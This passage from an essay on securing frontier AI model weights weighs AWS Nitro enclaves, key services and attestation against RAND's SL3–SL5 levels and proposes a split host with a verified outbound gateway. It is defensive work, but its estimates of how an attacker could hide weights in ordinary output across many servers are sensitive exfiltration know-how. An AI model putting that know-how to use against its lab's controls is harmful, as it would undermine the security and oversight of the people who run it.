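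The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the protected environment. AWS customers usually keep the master key in KMS, outside the guest. A lab could run its own key service in an enclave, but enclaves have no persistent storage and stop whenever their parent guest stops. The lab would have to keep copies of the key in the memory of several enclaves on different servers and transfer it securely to each new one. This is possible but difficult, and the weights would still have to leave the enclave to reach an accelerator.

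The lab must also specify, audit and sign all the code in the environment in advance. AWS's image attestation handles most of this, and a reproducible build lets a second party confirm that the running program matches the audited source. But auditing is only realistic for a small program. A validly signed image containing Linux, a GPU driver and PyTorch can still have undiscovered flaws.

For SL5, RAND adds a team of experts who search for zero-days in every component that protects the weights. A lab can search its own image, but it can't read the source code of the Nitro Hypervisor or the cards. Saidi has promised third parties access to the Isolation Engine, which would help with one component. An ordinary public cloud server also lacks three other protections that RAND called for in 2024: physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold weights, completely isolated networks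 for training and research, and hardware that exposes a model's answers while keeping its weights sealed.

A carefully configured Nitro server could be part of an SL3 system. It does not meet the SL4 conditions, mainly because of the physical threat, the location of the key and the amount of code around the weights. It is much further from meeting the SL5 conditions.

Newer proposals try to limit where the weights are readable. The industry task force's draft SL5 standard relies on the accelerator for this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one way it could work. The accelerator would attest to a key service, receive the data key itself and decrypt the weights in its own memory. The processor and its Linux system would only pass along ciphertext, so a flaw in them would not expose the weights. The accelerator's firmware would then have to be trustworthy, which is a smaller but nontrivial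 problem.

The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* approaches SL5 through user privacy. It predicts, with about 70% confidence, that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services by mid-2027 in which even the provider cannot read users' queries. The boundary that keeps queries private could also protect the weights, so an attacker would have to break it to steal them. This would give labs a commercial reason to pay for the protection, although the boundary would depend on signatures in the same way.

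### Is a practical middle path good enough?

Labs already run frontier models on rented accelerators, and hardware designed for SL5 may not be ready until 2028 or 2029. The practical alternative is to combine existing measures: full servers, attested images without logins, keys that no single person can release, strict control of outgoing traffic, and small verified components where they help most. An attacker who broke into the model server would still have to get terabytes past a separate barrier, and each additional step would give the lab another chance to notice. Verification is also becoming practical enough to include, as the AI-assisted proof of the xv6 kernel showed. A lab that rejects these measures because they fall short of SL5 will be less protected in the meantime against all attackers, including the criminals and ordinary state operations that the measures could stop.

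The main objection is that a top-priority state operation can try every route and needs only one to work. If the routes were independent and had chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on, the attacker's overall chance would be:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in through a co-tenant escape and a 50% chance through a flaw in the guest's software, for a combined chance of 52.5%. A perfect proof of isolation between guests would reduce this only to 50%, and the attacker could also recruit an insider or bribe a technician. Theft of weights is permanent, since the lab can't change them as it would a stolen password. A lab's managers or a regulator might also take a label such as "formally verified" to mean that a more dangerous model could safely run on the same servers, which could leave the world worse off than no verification would.

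This objection is convincing against any claim that such a host reaches SL5, but it is a much weaker reason to do nothing, because the same arithmetic shows where effort would help. Reducing the attacker's chance of success through the guest software from 50% to 20% would lower their overall chance from 52.5% to 24%. The middle path is worth taking if the lab treats it as protection up to roughly SL3, with some benefit above that, and decides what it may host accordingly. The verified code also has to sit between the model and the outside world, where present designs have little of it.

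### A split host for keys and outgoing traffic

Rushby's network encryption device had the same problem in miniature, with a large untrusted program that handled secrets and small trusted ones that controlled what left the machine. An accelerator server could follow the same plan with three compartments:

- **Keys.** A small program checks attestations, obtains the data key and decrypts the weights. If the accelerator supports it, the program encrypts them again for the accelerator alone.
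- **Model.** Linux, the driver, the machine-learning library and the accelerators are here. This compartment has no network device.
- **Gateway.** A second small program owns the network device. It accepts only replies in a fixed format, each tied to a real request and limited in length, and it counts the total sent.

A small verified kernel or isolation engine beneath them would control the stage-two tables and program the IOMMU so that the accelerators could reach only the model compartment's memory and a defined buffer for incoming weights. The developers would have to prove that the model compartment can send data out only through the gateway, and that the gateway enforces its limits. The kernel and the gateway could each be a few thousand lines long. If the accelerator can't decrypt the weights itself, Linux will have access to them unencrypted, and the gateway becomes the main protection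 against an intruder in the model compartment.

A Nitro enclave is a poor fit for the gateway because it can reach the outside world only through its parent guest, which owns the network device. A lab could build something closer to the split design from separate guests, by putting the model servers on a private network with rules that allow them to contact only a set of gateway guests. AWS's networking hardware applies such rules outside the guest, so an intruder who controlled Linux on a model server could not simply switch them off. The gateways and key services could run on Graviton5, where the Isolation Engine would protect them from other tenants. The lab would still need to require two people to approve any change to the network rules, since someone with its administrator account could otherwise remove them.

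For a large model, the boundary has to enclose the whole group of connected servers. The chips in a Trainium3 UltraServer exchange data directly across all 36 servers, so a gateway on one server would be useless if an intruder could move the weights to another server with a weaker gateway.

The gateway also can't recognize every theft, because an attacker can encode weights as ordinary-looking text. Suppose a server normally sends 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second at four bytes each, or 40,000 bytes a second. If an attacker used all of that capacity, a terabyte would take:

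10¹² ÷ 40,000 = 25 million seconds ≈ 289 days

An attacker who controlled 1,000 such servers and sent a different part of the weights from each would need about seven hours, but users would notice at once that they were getting nonsense replies. Hiding the weights in 1% of the traffic would take about 29 days. The limits therefore have to cover all the servers running a model as a group, and the lab has to look for accounts that collect unusually large amounts of output over weeks.
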